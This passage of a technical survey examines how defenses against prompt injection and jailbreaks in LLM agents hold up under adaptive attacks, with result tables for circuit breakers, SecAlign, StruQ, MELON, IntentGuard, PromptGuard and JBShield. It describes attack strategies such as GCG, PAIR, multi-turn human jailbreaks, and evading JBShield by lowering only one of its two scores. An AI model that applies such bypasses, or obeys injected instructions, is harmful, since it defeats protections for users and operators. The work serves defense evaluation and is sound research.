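| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
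| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defense, whereas the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a new defense on that model with the fixed attack could truthfully report an ASR of 0% even if the defense did nothing.

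PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from blocking documents in general. Protect AI's filter reduced ordinary task completion as much and still let 90% of attacks through.

The other five defenses did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported ASR of 2% on fixed attacks and 96% under the new ones. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized prompt, and 100% of the time against both circuit breakers and StruQ, another training-based defense. Data Sentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key, had missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests. The new attacker made the protected model do the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about as accurately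 as with no defense. Most of the 12 original papers had reported an ASR near zero.

In tests of MELON, an attacker's search removed most of the protection without any knowledge of the defense, and knowing the design removed most of the rest. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarize the same data. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the data probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker with no information about the defense succeeded 76% of the time, because its search happened to find injections that took effect only in the normal run. An attacker with the paper and the implementation soon began to look for such injections deliberately, and succeeded 95% of the time.

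These figures can't be used to rank the defenses, because the test set-ups and attacks differed. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating their attacks as a new target. Surviving them is necessary, but a defense that does so may still fail against a better attacker. The researchers' finding is about defenses that rely on a model or classifier to recognize or resist an attack. They left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen cases.

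### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared the contest with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This gap overstates the advantage of a human attacker, because the human result pools everyone who took part, often hundreds of people for a single combination, while the search had one run at each. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A single skilled person therefore did about as well as a single run of the search, and several independent runs would probably have improved the search's result.

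The pooled figure also doesn't show how often people failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. MELON stopped nearly all of the submissions, but it still failed if the measure is whether any submission achieved the goal. How much this difference matters to an operator depends on how many submissions an attacker can make.

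### The same defenses under old and new attacks

An optimized attack may succeed because it is stronger than a fixed one, even if the attacker ignored the defense. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) include a comparison that separates the effect of optimizing an attack from the effect of adapting it to the defense. They tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent. In half of the cases the attacker tried to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and in the other half to steal data. One agent used Vicuna-7B with a prompt that explained how to use tools, and the other used Llama3-8B, which its developers had trained to use them. The attacker could inspect the agent, the defense and all the prompts.

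The adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both agents. Without any defense or optimization, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and only 9% on Llama. Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defenses, a perplexity filter and paraphrasing, against attack strings optimized on the undefended agent. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, including most machine-optimized strings. Paraphrasing rewrites incoming text to try to break such strings.

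| Defense | Agent | ASR, optimized without the defense | ASR, optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns are for optimized attacks, so the difference between them comes mainly from adapting to the defense. The attack method also changed somewhat, since the attack on the perplexity filter had to produce readable text. Detectors also failed against adapted attacks. A trained classifier flagged 61% of the original injections against each agent, but only 1% of the adapted ones against Vicuna and 10% against Llama.

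Zhan and colleagues tested small models with one defense at a time, and did not measure how the defenses affected harmless use. Their attacks also targeted only the agent's next action. Stealing data took two actions, and the average attack success rate for those cases was 68% on Vicuna, compared with 90% for direct harm. An attack that targeted both actions might succeed more often.

Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison on its own product, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make Gemini reveal private information from a conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker had to write one injection that would work in many conversations, without seeing the private data in any of them. The researchers optimized each injection on one set of invented conversations and measured its attack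 success rate (ASR) on another. An attack method's score is the ASR of its best injection.

One evaluation tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods, for a total of 24 combinations. In the non-adaptive test, the researchers optimized the injections against the model alone and then added the defense. In the adaptive test, they optimized the injections with the defense already in place. The adaptive attack did as well or better in 16 combinations and worse in the other eight.

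In principle, an adaptive attacker should do at least as well as one who reuses an injection made for the undefended model, because the adaptive attacker could reuse it too. Shi and colleagues suspect the problem that Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers, where a defense can make the model's responses a poor guide for the attacker's search without making the model safer. The search then gets stuck, while an injection from the undefended model still works. If the reused injection succeeds more often, that is evidence that the adaptive attack was too weak. Developers should therefore run both tests and report the higher ASR for each defense.

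For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model on thousands of successful injections paired with safe responses. The researchers first tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 on 1,799 prompts that involved tools absent from the safety training, with injections they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then optimized new injections against each model. The table gives the results for stealing a passport number through email, a tool included in the safety training, and through a calendar, which was not included.

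| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

In TAP and the actor-critic method, a language model writes and revises injections in ordinary language, while beam search adds odd strings of tokens. The training almost eliminated successful beam search attacks, even for the calendar. Its effect on attacks in ordinary language was smaller and less consistent. Against TAP, the ASR fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar, but against the actor-critic method it fell more for the calendar, so the results don't show a consistent failure to generalize to a new tool. Over all six comparisons, the ASR fell by 47 points on average.

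The contrast between 18% and 94.6% somewhat overstates the effect of adaptation, because 18% is an average over many injections and several tools, while 94.6% is for the best injection in a single scenario. Even so, Shi and colleagues say that the first test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's security.

### More attempts

A tester can also underestimate an attacker by stopping too early. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured this with a benchmark of 21 scenarios, such as a research assistant that must not let forged authority persuade it to accept a paper and a coding assistant that must not reveal a previous user's password. One language model attacked and another defended. After each failure, the attacker read the defender's reply and tried again, up to 15 times. The defender started afresh every time, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

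The 945 contests used three models in both roles. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won after a given number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts in the conference abstract, while the lower figures in the table come from the fuller version of the paper. A broader scoring rule that also counts forbidden text in quotations and refusals raises the overall attack success rate from 11.4% to 16.1%. Under either rule, a test with one attempt would have missed almost every failure, and the success rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt.

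An attack that succeeds on 0.5% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be too high or too low. It is too high when some goals are harder than others. Suppose p is 1% for half of the attacker's goals and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts at each goal will succeed on 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. Repeating the same text also doesn't help against a system that always gives the same answer.

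The formula's estimate is too low when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues tested this on three scenarios, giving two groups of attackers 15 attempts per contest. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none of 36. The contests were few, and two of the 13 wins were doubtful because the defender had approved a repaired version of some unsafe code. Even without those two wins, the difference is large, and the number of attempts can't explain it because both groups had the same number.

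The choice of attacker also affected the result. Against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 won 3 of 105 contests as the attacker, an attack success rate of 2.9%, while another copy of Claude won 15, or 14.3%. A tester who had only GPT-5.4 would have reported the lower rate. An attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks, which makes the defender look safer than it would against a person.

Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful series of attacks without letting the attacker change them. The series worked again in 67% of trials against the original defender, but in only 12% against the other two models. A fixed test set of successful attacks on one model can thus make a different model look secure when nobody has yet tried to attack it. But the series that had beaten GPT-5.4 transferred well to Gemini, which they beat in 26 of 36 trials.

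Starting fresh on every attempt puts the defender at a disadvantage. In another experiment, a defender that remembered the earlier attempts lost 31% of contests, compared with 57% for one that did not. An operator who can link a user's conversations would have some of the same advantage.

### How to tell a strong defense from a weak attack

When an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to check the attack. They build a version of the defended model with a weakness that they know is there, then see whether the attack finds it. They designed this "binarization test" for image classifiers, where the attacker may change an image x by at most a distance ε. It has four steps:

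1. Make many slightly changed copies of x. Some have changes well below ε, and others have changes of exactly ε.
2. Keep every layer of the defended model except the last. Train a new last layer to label the small changes 0 and the large ones 1.
3. Check that the new layer labels all of these copies correctly. If so, at least one permitted change is certain to flip the label of x from 0 to 1.
4. Run the original attack on the new model and record whether it finds any change that flips the label.

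The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. The attack is also compared with random changes to the images. If these flip the label as often as the attack does, the planted weakness is too easy to find and passing means little.

The design keeps nearly all of the defended model, so anything in the model that confuses an attack should also confuse it in the test. Defenses that include a detector need two tests, one where the attack must find a change that the detector doesn't flag and another where it must find a change that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

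Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defenses, all of which had been broken by the end of the study. It would have flagged the original evaluations of 11 of them. One evaluation scored 0.04, meaning that for 96% of images its attack missed a weakness that certainly existed. The researchers found a programming error that changed the model's behavior during the attack. After they fixed it and allowed 75 search steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less. In another evaluation, the attack did not account for the detector it was supposed to defeat. A better attack reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

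The two faulty evaluations that passed show the limits of the method. In one, the attack worked correctly but the researchers had given it the wrong labels, an error that disappears in the modified model. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to exploit that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but a high score removes only one reason for doubt.

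Evaluators can't apply the test directly to a chatbot, because text has no agreed distance ε, but they can use the same principle. The simplest check is to run the attack on the undefended model. AgentDojo's fixed attack fails this check on GPT-5 Mini, where it scored 0% without a defense. A more demanding check would be to plant a known gap in the defended system, for example by making the cinema's filter ignore every message that contains a certain rare word. If an attack with a large budget can't find the gap, its failure against the unmodified filter is weak evidence that the filter works.

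### IntentGuard, a defense whose developers attacked it

Some developers now run adaptive attacks on their own defenses before they publish. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, did so for IntentGuard, a defense for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. IntentGuard makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow, then compares each one with the input to find its source. If an instruction came from untrusted data, such as a web page, IntentGuard hides the passage containing it and runs the model again.

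The stated threat model is demanding because the attacker knows the defense's algorithm and settings, as well as the model's weights. The evaluation used three attacks adapted to the defense. Beam search and GCG searched for text that would steer both the model's reasoning and its actions past the defense. In PAIR, a language model revised the injection after reading the target's reasoning. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

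| Model and benchmark | Fixed template | Beam search | GCG | PAIR | PAIR with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AgentDojo | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 9.2% | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, AgentDojo | 5.1% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, Mind2Web | 5.2% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, Mind2Web | 6.1% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 72.6% |

This evaluation is better than most. The attacks work well on undefended models, which is the simplest check. The developers also report that IntentGuard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks, and that the share of these tasks completed fell in only one of four set-ups, from 84% to 81%. AgentDojo has 97 such tasks, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

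The weak point of this evaluation is that two of the attacks, GCG and beam search, may not have been strong enough. Without a defense, GCG succeeded 62% to 64% of the time and the fixed template only 46% to 49%. With IntentGuard, GCG and beam search did about as well as the template, or slightly worse. An attacker with full access to the model should gain something from optimizing against the defense. The results would look the same whether IntentGuard removed that advantage or only interfered with the search, as Shi and colleagues suspect happened in eight of their comparisons. Only PAIR did clearly better than the template, so the claim of robustness to adaptive attacks depends mostly on that one method.

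IntentGuard can catch only the instructions that the model lists. Kang and colleagues report that during the PAIR attack on AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B carried out 30.2% of all the instructions it received, counting both the user's and the attacker's. This total consisted of 19.3% that it had listed and 10.9% that it had not, so more than a third of the instructions it obeyed were missing from its list. A stronger attacker would try to increase that share. The results are good evidence that IntentGuard resists simple injections and one kind of automated attacker, but they provide less evidence that it resists skilled people or a search as extensive as the one Nasr and colleagues used.

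### Whether the assumed attacker is realistic

Few real attackers can inspect a company's model, as Zhan and colleagues' attacker could. Deployed filters don't normally show users how suspicious they rated a message, but Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack this information when they tested filters. A defense can therefore fail such an evaluation even if it would have stopped everyone likely to attack it. Most of these tests also don't account for operators limiting the number of attempts or suspending accounts after repeated failures.

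However, small budgets were enough. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to succeed with no defense, and medians of 14 to 46 against the seven defenses in the table. Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. People in the contest beat defenses without knowing which ones they faced. Limits on attempts also help less when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can run their own copy of a public filter, refine an injection against it and send the finished version once. Shi and colleagues' attackers practised on invented conversations, and their injections still worked on new ones.

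Another complaint is that these studies treat any break as a defeat, although partial protection has value. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend filters as one limited layer among several. Shi and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should combine defenses to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to notice. Their best example is a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. Against Gemini 2.5, the warning cut TAP's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. That is a large improvement from a few added sentences, but it was measured in a single scenario, and the warning could interfere when a user does want to share private details.

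Jain and colleagues found a similar but uneven benefit. They told defenders to trust the main part of a document over later additions that contradict it, and let the attacker adapt as usual. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Attacks that relied on forged authority succeeded in 23 of 90 contests without the instruction and in none with it, while attacks on a stored password succeeded in 18 of 45 either way. An operator of a system that stores passwords who relied on the six-scenario average would therefore expect protection that the instruction didn't provide.

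Whether partial protection is worth having therefore depends on how much harder it makes the relevant attack and how much it interferes with ordinary use. PIGuard raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46, and 29% of attacks never succeeded within the limit, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks. A bank might accept that loss for an agent that can move money, but few people would accept it in an assistant that summarizes their email. An operator can make this choice only if developers publish both the ASR at several budgets, as Jain and colleagues do, and the defense's effect on harmless work, rather than a single ASR from a fixed set of attacks.

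## Follow-up studies of single defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections

Nasr and colleagues measured new attack success rates for twelve defenses, but readers can rarely tell from a single new rate which change in the test made a defense fail. They may be able to tell when several teams have tested the same defense in different ways. Circuit breakers, SecAlign and JBShield each had impressive first results and later failed a test that differed from the first in identifiable ways.

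### Circuit breakers

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse, but if an attacker gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the process of generating that text. They reasoned that attacks vary endlessly, but that the internal activity behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack used.

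Their training uses one collection of harmful text and one of ordinary conversations. For models that already refuse well, they removed the requests from the harmful collection and kept only the answers, because a model that saw the request might refuse and never produce the activity they wanted to disrupt. Let h(x) be the original model's activations on a text x, and h′(x) those of the model in training. For harmful text, the training minimizes

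max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))),

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For ordinary text, it minimizes the distance between h(x) and h′(x). All the weight is on the first goal at the start, and the two have equal weight by the end. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary text but tends to break down into gibberish when it starts a harmful answer.

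Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" and claim that it works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". They did not train on particular attack methods, but they used fixed attacks from HarmBench's validation set to help choose the settings. They tested two models on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, some of which appear below with their ASRs.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
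|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker alters the input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Mean of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Circuit breakers improved on R2D2, the defense trained against GCG. In the same test, PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time against R2D2 and 23.3% against Mistral with circuit breakers, though GCG succeeded slightly more often against circuit breakers than against R2D2. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm and tested them on others, protection was strongest for subjects close to the training category. Training on cybercrime alone generalized less well than training on broader categories.

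The result for the embedding attack was the first that follow-up work overturned. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. The attacker adjusts these numbers directly, so the input need not correspond to any text a person could type. Only someone running their own copy of the model can do this. Zou and colleagues call the threat model unrealistically strong, but they included it to represent the worst case.

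Schwinn and Geisler repeated the attack with three modifications, without tuning the new settings. One modification dealt with the original attack's sensitivity to its step size. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that the attack success rate rose to 100% on both released models, up 84 points for Mistral and 90 for Llama 3. The defended models and the type of access were the same as before, so the low original figures came largely from a weak search. An attacker limited to text might not do as well. Kumar and colleagues' program for generating attack strings broke circuit breakers on only 10 of 520 requests.

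Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested defenses against attackers who had only a chat window. Experienced red teamers tried to get answers to 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes and unlimited turns for each. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second started over, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to one turn and used with its default settings. They counted a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

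| Defense | How it works | Six automated attacks combined | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful internal activity | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains against disturbances inside the model | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | Combines circuit breakers with related methods | 0.0% (Zou and colleagues' figure) | 70.4% |

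The scoring was stricter for human attacks than for automated ones, so it doesn't explain the gap. A human success counted only if the red teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all accepted it, while an automated success had to be accepted only by GPT-4o and one person.

The result for Cygnet, a model from Gray Swan AI, needs more caution. Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on it themselves, and their system prompt may have differed from the one in the original test. But their scoring favored Cygnet. Its API let a conversation continue after the circuit breaker had triggered, and including requests that people could break only after that point would raise the figure from 70.4% to 77.5%. Cygnet had matched or beaten plain circuit breakers on every automated attack, yet people broke it more often, so automated results were a poor guide even to which defense was stronger.

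The number of turns is the most obvious difference between the two tests. Across all four defenses, about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues had restricted their claim to single-turn conversations, but only in the paper's closing section. The human attackers could also invent new approaches and choose among three settings for the randomness of the model's answers. Li and colleagues didn't test human attackers limited to a single turn, so they can't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of human skill. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning broke circuit breakers every time, so human skill wasn't essential.

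The red teamers also noticed a side effect that the original tests had missed. Circuit breakers had lowered Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational ability, only from 8.05 to 8.00. But several red teamers reported that particular words set off the gibberish, and one found that a single such response spoiled the rest of the conversation. Their remarks are weak evidence about ordinary use, because they were few and spent their time on harmful subjects. Still, the remarks are a reason to test harmless conversations on sensitive subjects such as medicine.

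Li and colleagues sent their results to the defenses' developers before publication. In their NeurIPS 2024 abstract, Zou and colleagues kept the phrase about unseen attacks and did not limit it to single-turn attacks.

### StruQ, SecAlign and a single injected sentence

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. Both use reserved tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data, and a filter removes those tokens from incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ trains the model on examples whose data contains planted instructions. The training minimizes −log p(y₁ | x), where x is the input and y₁ is the correct response to the user, to make that response more likely.

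Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is only half of what the model needs to learn. A language model can produce an enormous number of different responses, so making one of them more likely does little to suppress another. SecAlign therefore also trains against y₂, the response that obeys the planted instruction. Its loss is

−log σ(β log [p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [p(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x)]),

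where p₀ is the probability under the original model, β is 0.1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, p and p₀ are equal, the expression in parentheses is 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the correct response as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of y₂ by 50, the expression rises to 5 and the loss falls to 0.007.

The training examples need no human labeling. Chen and colleagues took a public collection of instructions and answers and appended an instruction from one example to the data of another. The answer to the original instruction served as y₁, and the answer to the planted instruction as y₂. In 90% of cases, they planted the instruction with no disguise. In the rest, they used one simple trick, which makes it look as if the model has already finished the user's task.

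They also ran three far more sophisticated optimization attacks, including GCG, directly against the defended models, with full access to the models' internals. The strongest of the three succeeded 89% of the time on undefended Mistral 7B and 97% on undefended Llama 3 8B. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. The paper concludes from this that SecAlign "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

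Unless the paper specifies otherwise, each attack in the main tests used the same injected sentence, which told the model to print one particular word. An attack counted as a success only if the response began with that word. In terms of the claim with five blanks, T contained several new attack methods but essentially one injected task.

Jia and colleagues replaced that sentence with many tasks. Their first benchmark, OpenPromptInjection, uses seven kinds of language task, such as spam detection and summarization, and pairs them so that the user asks for one and the attacker for another. The second, MMLU-PI, uses multiple-choice exam questions. Because summaries are scored on a scale, Jia and colleagues measured an attack success value (ASV), the model's average score on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. For questions with right and wrong answers, the ASV is the share of cases in which the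 model gives the attacker's answer.

They tested the released versions of StruQ and SecAlign for Llama 3 8B. In the table, "adapted GCG" is a version of GCG that also imitates how the defenses mark instructions.

| Model | Score on ordinary tasks: OpenPromptInjection | Score on ordinary tasks: MMLU-PI | GCG: OpenPromptInjection | GCG: MMLU-PI | Adapted GCG: OpenPromptInjection | Adapted GCG: MMLU-PI |
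|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The 0.72 for SecAlign is the most striking result because the original test also included GCG. The attack succeeded in 18 of only 25 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 86%, but even 52% is far above the original 8%. The 0.24 on the other benchmark comes from 50 cases. SecAlign still did clearly better than StruQ on both benchmarks.

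Varied tasks are probably the main reason for the change, since the same attack did three times as well on one set of tasks as on the other. But the studies also differ in where they put the optimized text, which Chen and colleagues placed after the injected instruction and Jia and colleagues placed between the data and the instruction. A test that changed only the injected task would show how much each difference contributed.

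The loss of usefulness has a clearer explanation. Chen and colleagues measured usefulness by having GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, davinci-003. Undefended Mistral and Llama both won more than 70% of these comparisons, and SecAlign didn't lower their scores. But two models can both easily beat a weak model even when one is noticeably worse than the other. Jia and colleagues compared the defended Llama models directly with the undefended one. A model that had lost no usefulness should win about half the time, but the StruQ model won 21.6% of comparisons and the SecAlign model 36.4%.

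SecAlign also lowered the model's scores on ordinary tasks, although an operator relying on the original comparison would have expected no loss. On four-option exam questions, where guessing would earn 0.25, it cut the model's margin over guessing from 0.20 to 0.09.

The October 2025 version of *SecAlign*, published some months after this critique, still makes the claim about future attacks in its abstract. By then, Chen and colleagues had applied an improved method to a 70-billion-parameter model, Meta SecAlign, which they describe as more robust than existing industry solutions. Nasr and colleagues broke both Meta SecAlign and StruQ in nearly every case. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results against SecOPD, a newer defense that shares two developers with SecAlign. A fixed attack succeeded only 3.6% of the time, but an attacking model succeeded on 49.0% of single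 attempts and within ten attempts in 87.1% of cases.

### Instruction Hierarchy, PromptGuard and Attention Tracker

Jia and colleagues applied the same benchmarks to three other defenses. One of them, Instruction Hierarchy, which OpenAI built into GPT-4o mini, trains a model to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then any in data that a tool returns. On ordinary tasks, GPT-4o mini scored 0.71 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.73 on MMLU-PI. When a simple known attack asked for a different task, the model did the attacker's task about as well, scoring 0.68 and 0.75.

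Chen and colleagues had tested the same model with their single sentence and a simple attack, and found an ASR of 1%. The two studies used different injected tasks, and they may also have put the data in different positions. Chen and colleagues delivered the data as the output of a tool, which the hierarchy ranks lowest. If Jia and colleagues put it in the same message as the user's request, the hierarchy gave the model no basis for ranking the data below the request, and their test would be weak evidence about the defense as OpenAI designed it. Testers can isolate the effect of the hierarchy on varied tasks only if they keep the data in the same position.

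PromptGuard and Attention Tracker are detectors, so Jia and colleagues measured how often they raised false alarms and how often they missed attacks.

| Detector | Benchmark | AUROC | Clean inputs flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
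| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught every attack because it flagged almost every input. Attention Tracker checks whether the model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction to something in the data. On MMLU-PI, it missed 69% of attacks despite an AUROC of 1.00. An AUROC that high means some threshold would have separated nearly all attacks from nearly all clean inputs, but the detector's threshold was wrong for the exam questions in MMLU-PI. An operator could fix this by setting a new threshold on similar data. A new threshold would also reduce PromptGuard's false alarms on OpenPromptInjection, but PromptGuard would then miss some attacks.

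A new threshold wouldn't have helped much against an attacker who knew the detector. When Jia and colleagues optimized injections to lower Attention Tracker's suspicion, it missed 66% of attacks on OpenPromptInjection and all of them on MMLU-PI. When the attack could also reword the injected instruction, it missed 96% on OpenPromptInjection. These tests used one small model and the same 50 and 25 cases as before, but Attention Tracker had caught every ordinary attack on OpenPromptInjection, so the misses there were clearly due to adapting the attacks to the detector.

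### JBShield, broken by lowering one of two scores

JBShield had already passed an adaptive test when other researchers broke it. It reads a model's activations and gives each prompt two scores. The toxic score measures how far the prompt lies from harmless prompts in the direction of harmful ones. The jailbreak score measures how far it lies from plain harmful requests in the direction of known jailbreaks. JBShield flags a prompt only if

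toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are fixed thresholds. It finds the jailbreak direction separately for each attack family, normally from 30 examples, and so assumes that the operator knows which family to expect.

According to Derya and Sunar, JBShield's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B against versions of GCG that they had modified to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal, and reported an attack success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar say they couldn't rerun the test because the JBShield paper doesn't describe the modified objective in detail and no code for it was public. Instead, they designed their own attacks on the same model, with full knowledge of the defense.

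They report each success rate as a share of the prompts for which the search produced a candidate attack, usually fewer than 100. The last column of the table converts these rates to successes out of all 100 HarmBench prompts.

| What the attack tried to lower | Prompts with a candidate attack | Reported ASR | Successes per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
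| The jailbreak score | 100 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Both scores, with equal weight | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| The toxic score and the tendency to refuse | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Over all 100 prompts, the combined attack in the last row did no better than lowering the toxic score alone, although Derya and Sunar present it as the strongest. More importantly, either attack succeeds on nearly half the prompts against a defense with a reported ASR of zero.

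JBShield flags a prompt only if two scores are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one. Similarly, if the cinema's filter blocks a message only when it asks for a film's ending and reads like a bedtime story, a visitor can get through by disguising either feature. Trying to lower both of JBShield's scores at once was much less effective, because changes that reduced one tended to raise the other. The developers' test may have missed this weakness because they pursued two goals at once, but nobody can be sure without knowing their exact objective.

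Recalibrating JBShield didn't remove the problem. Derya and Sunar calibrated it with 10 to 50 examples and ran a new attack on each version. The combined attack succeeded on 38 to 59 of the 100 prompts. JBShield has a second component, which adjusts the model's activations when it finds either signal. With that component in use, the attack still succeeded on 27 of 100 prompts.

### A repair tested by its own designers

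Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). JBShield reads one layer for each score, at the last token of the prompt. RTV reads three layers at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 measurements. Each measurement is the cosine between the model's activations and a "refusal direction", the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at that layer.

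RTV then asks whether the 15 measurements, f, look like those of an ordinary prompt. It computes the distance

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

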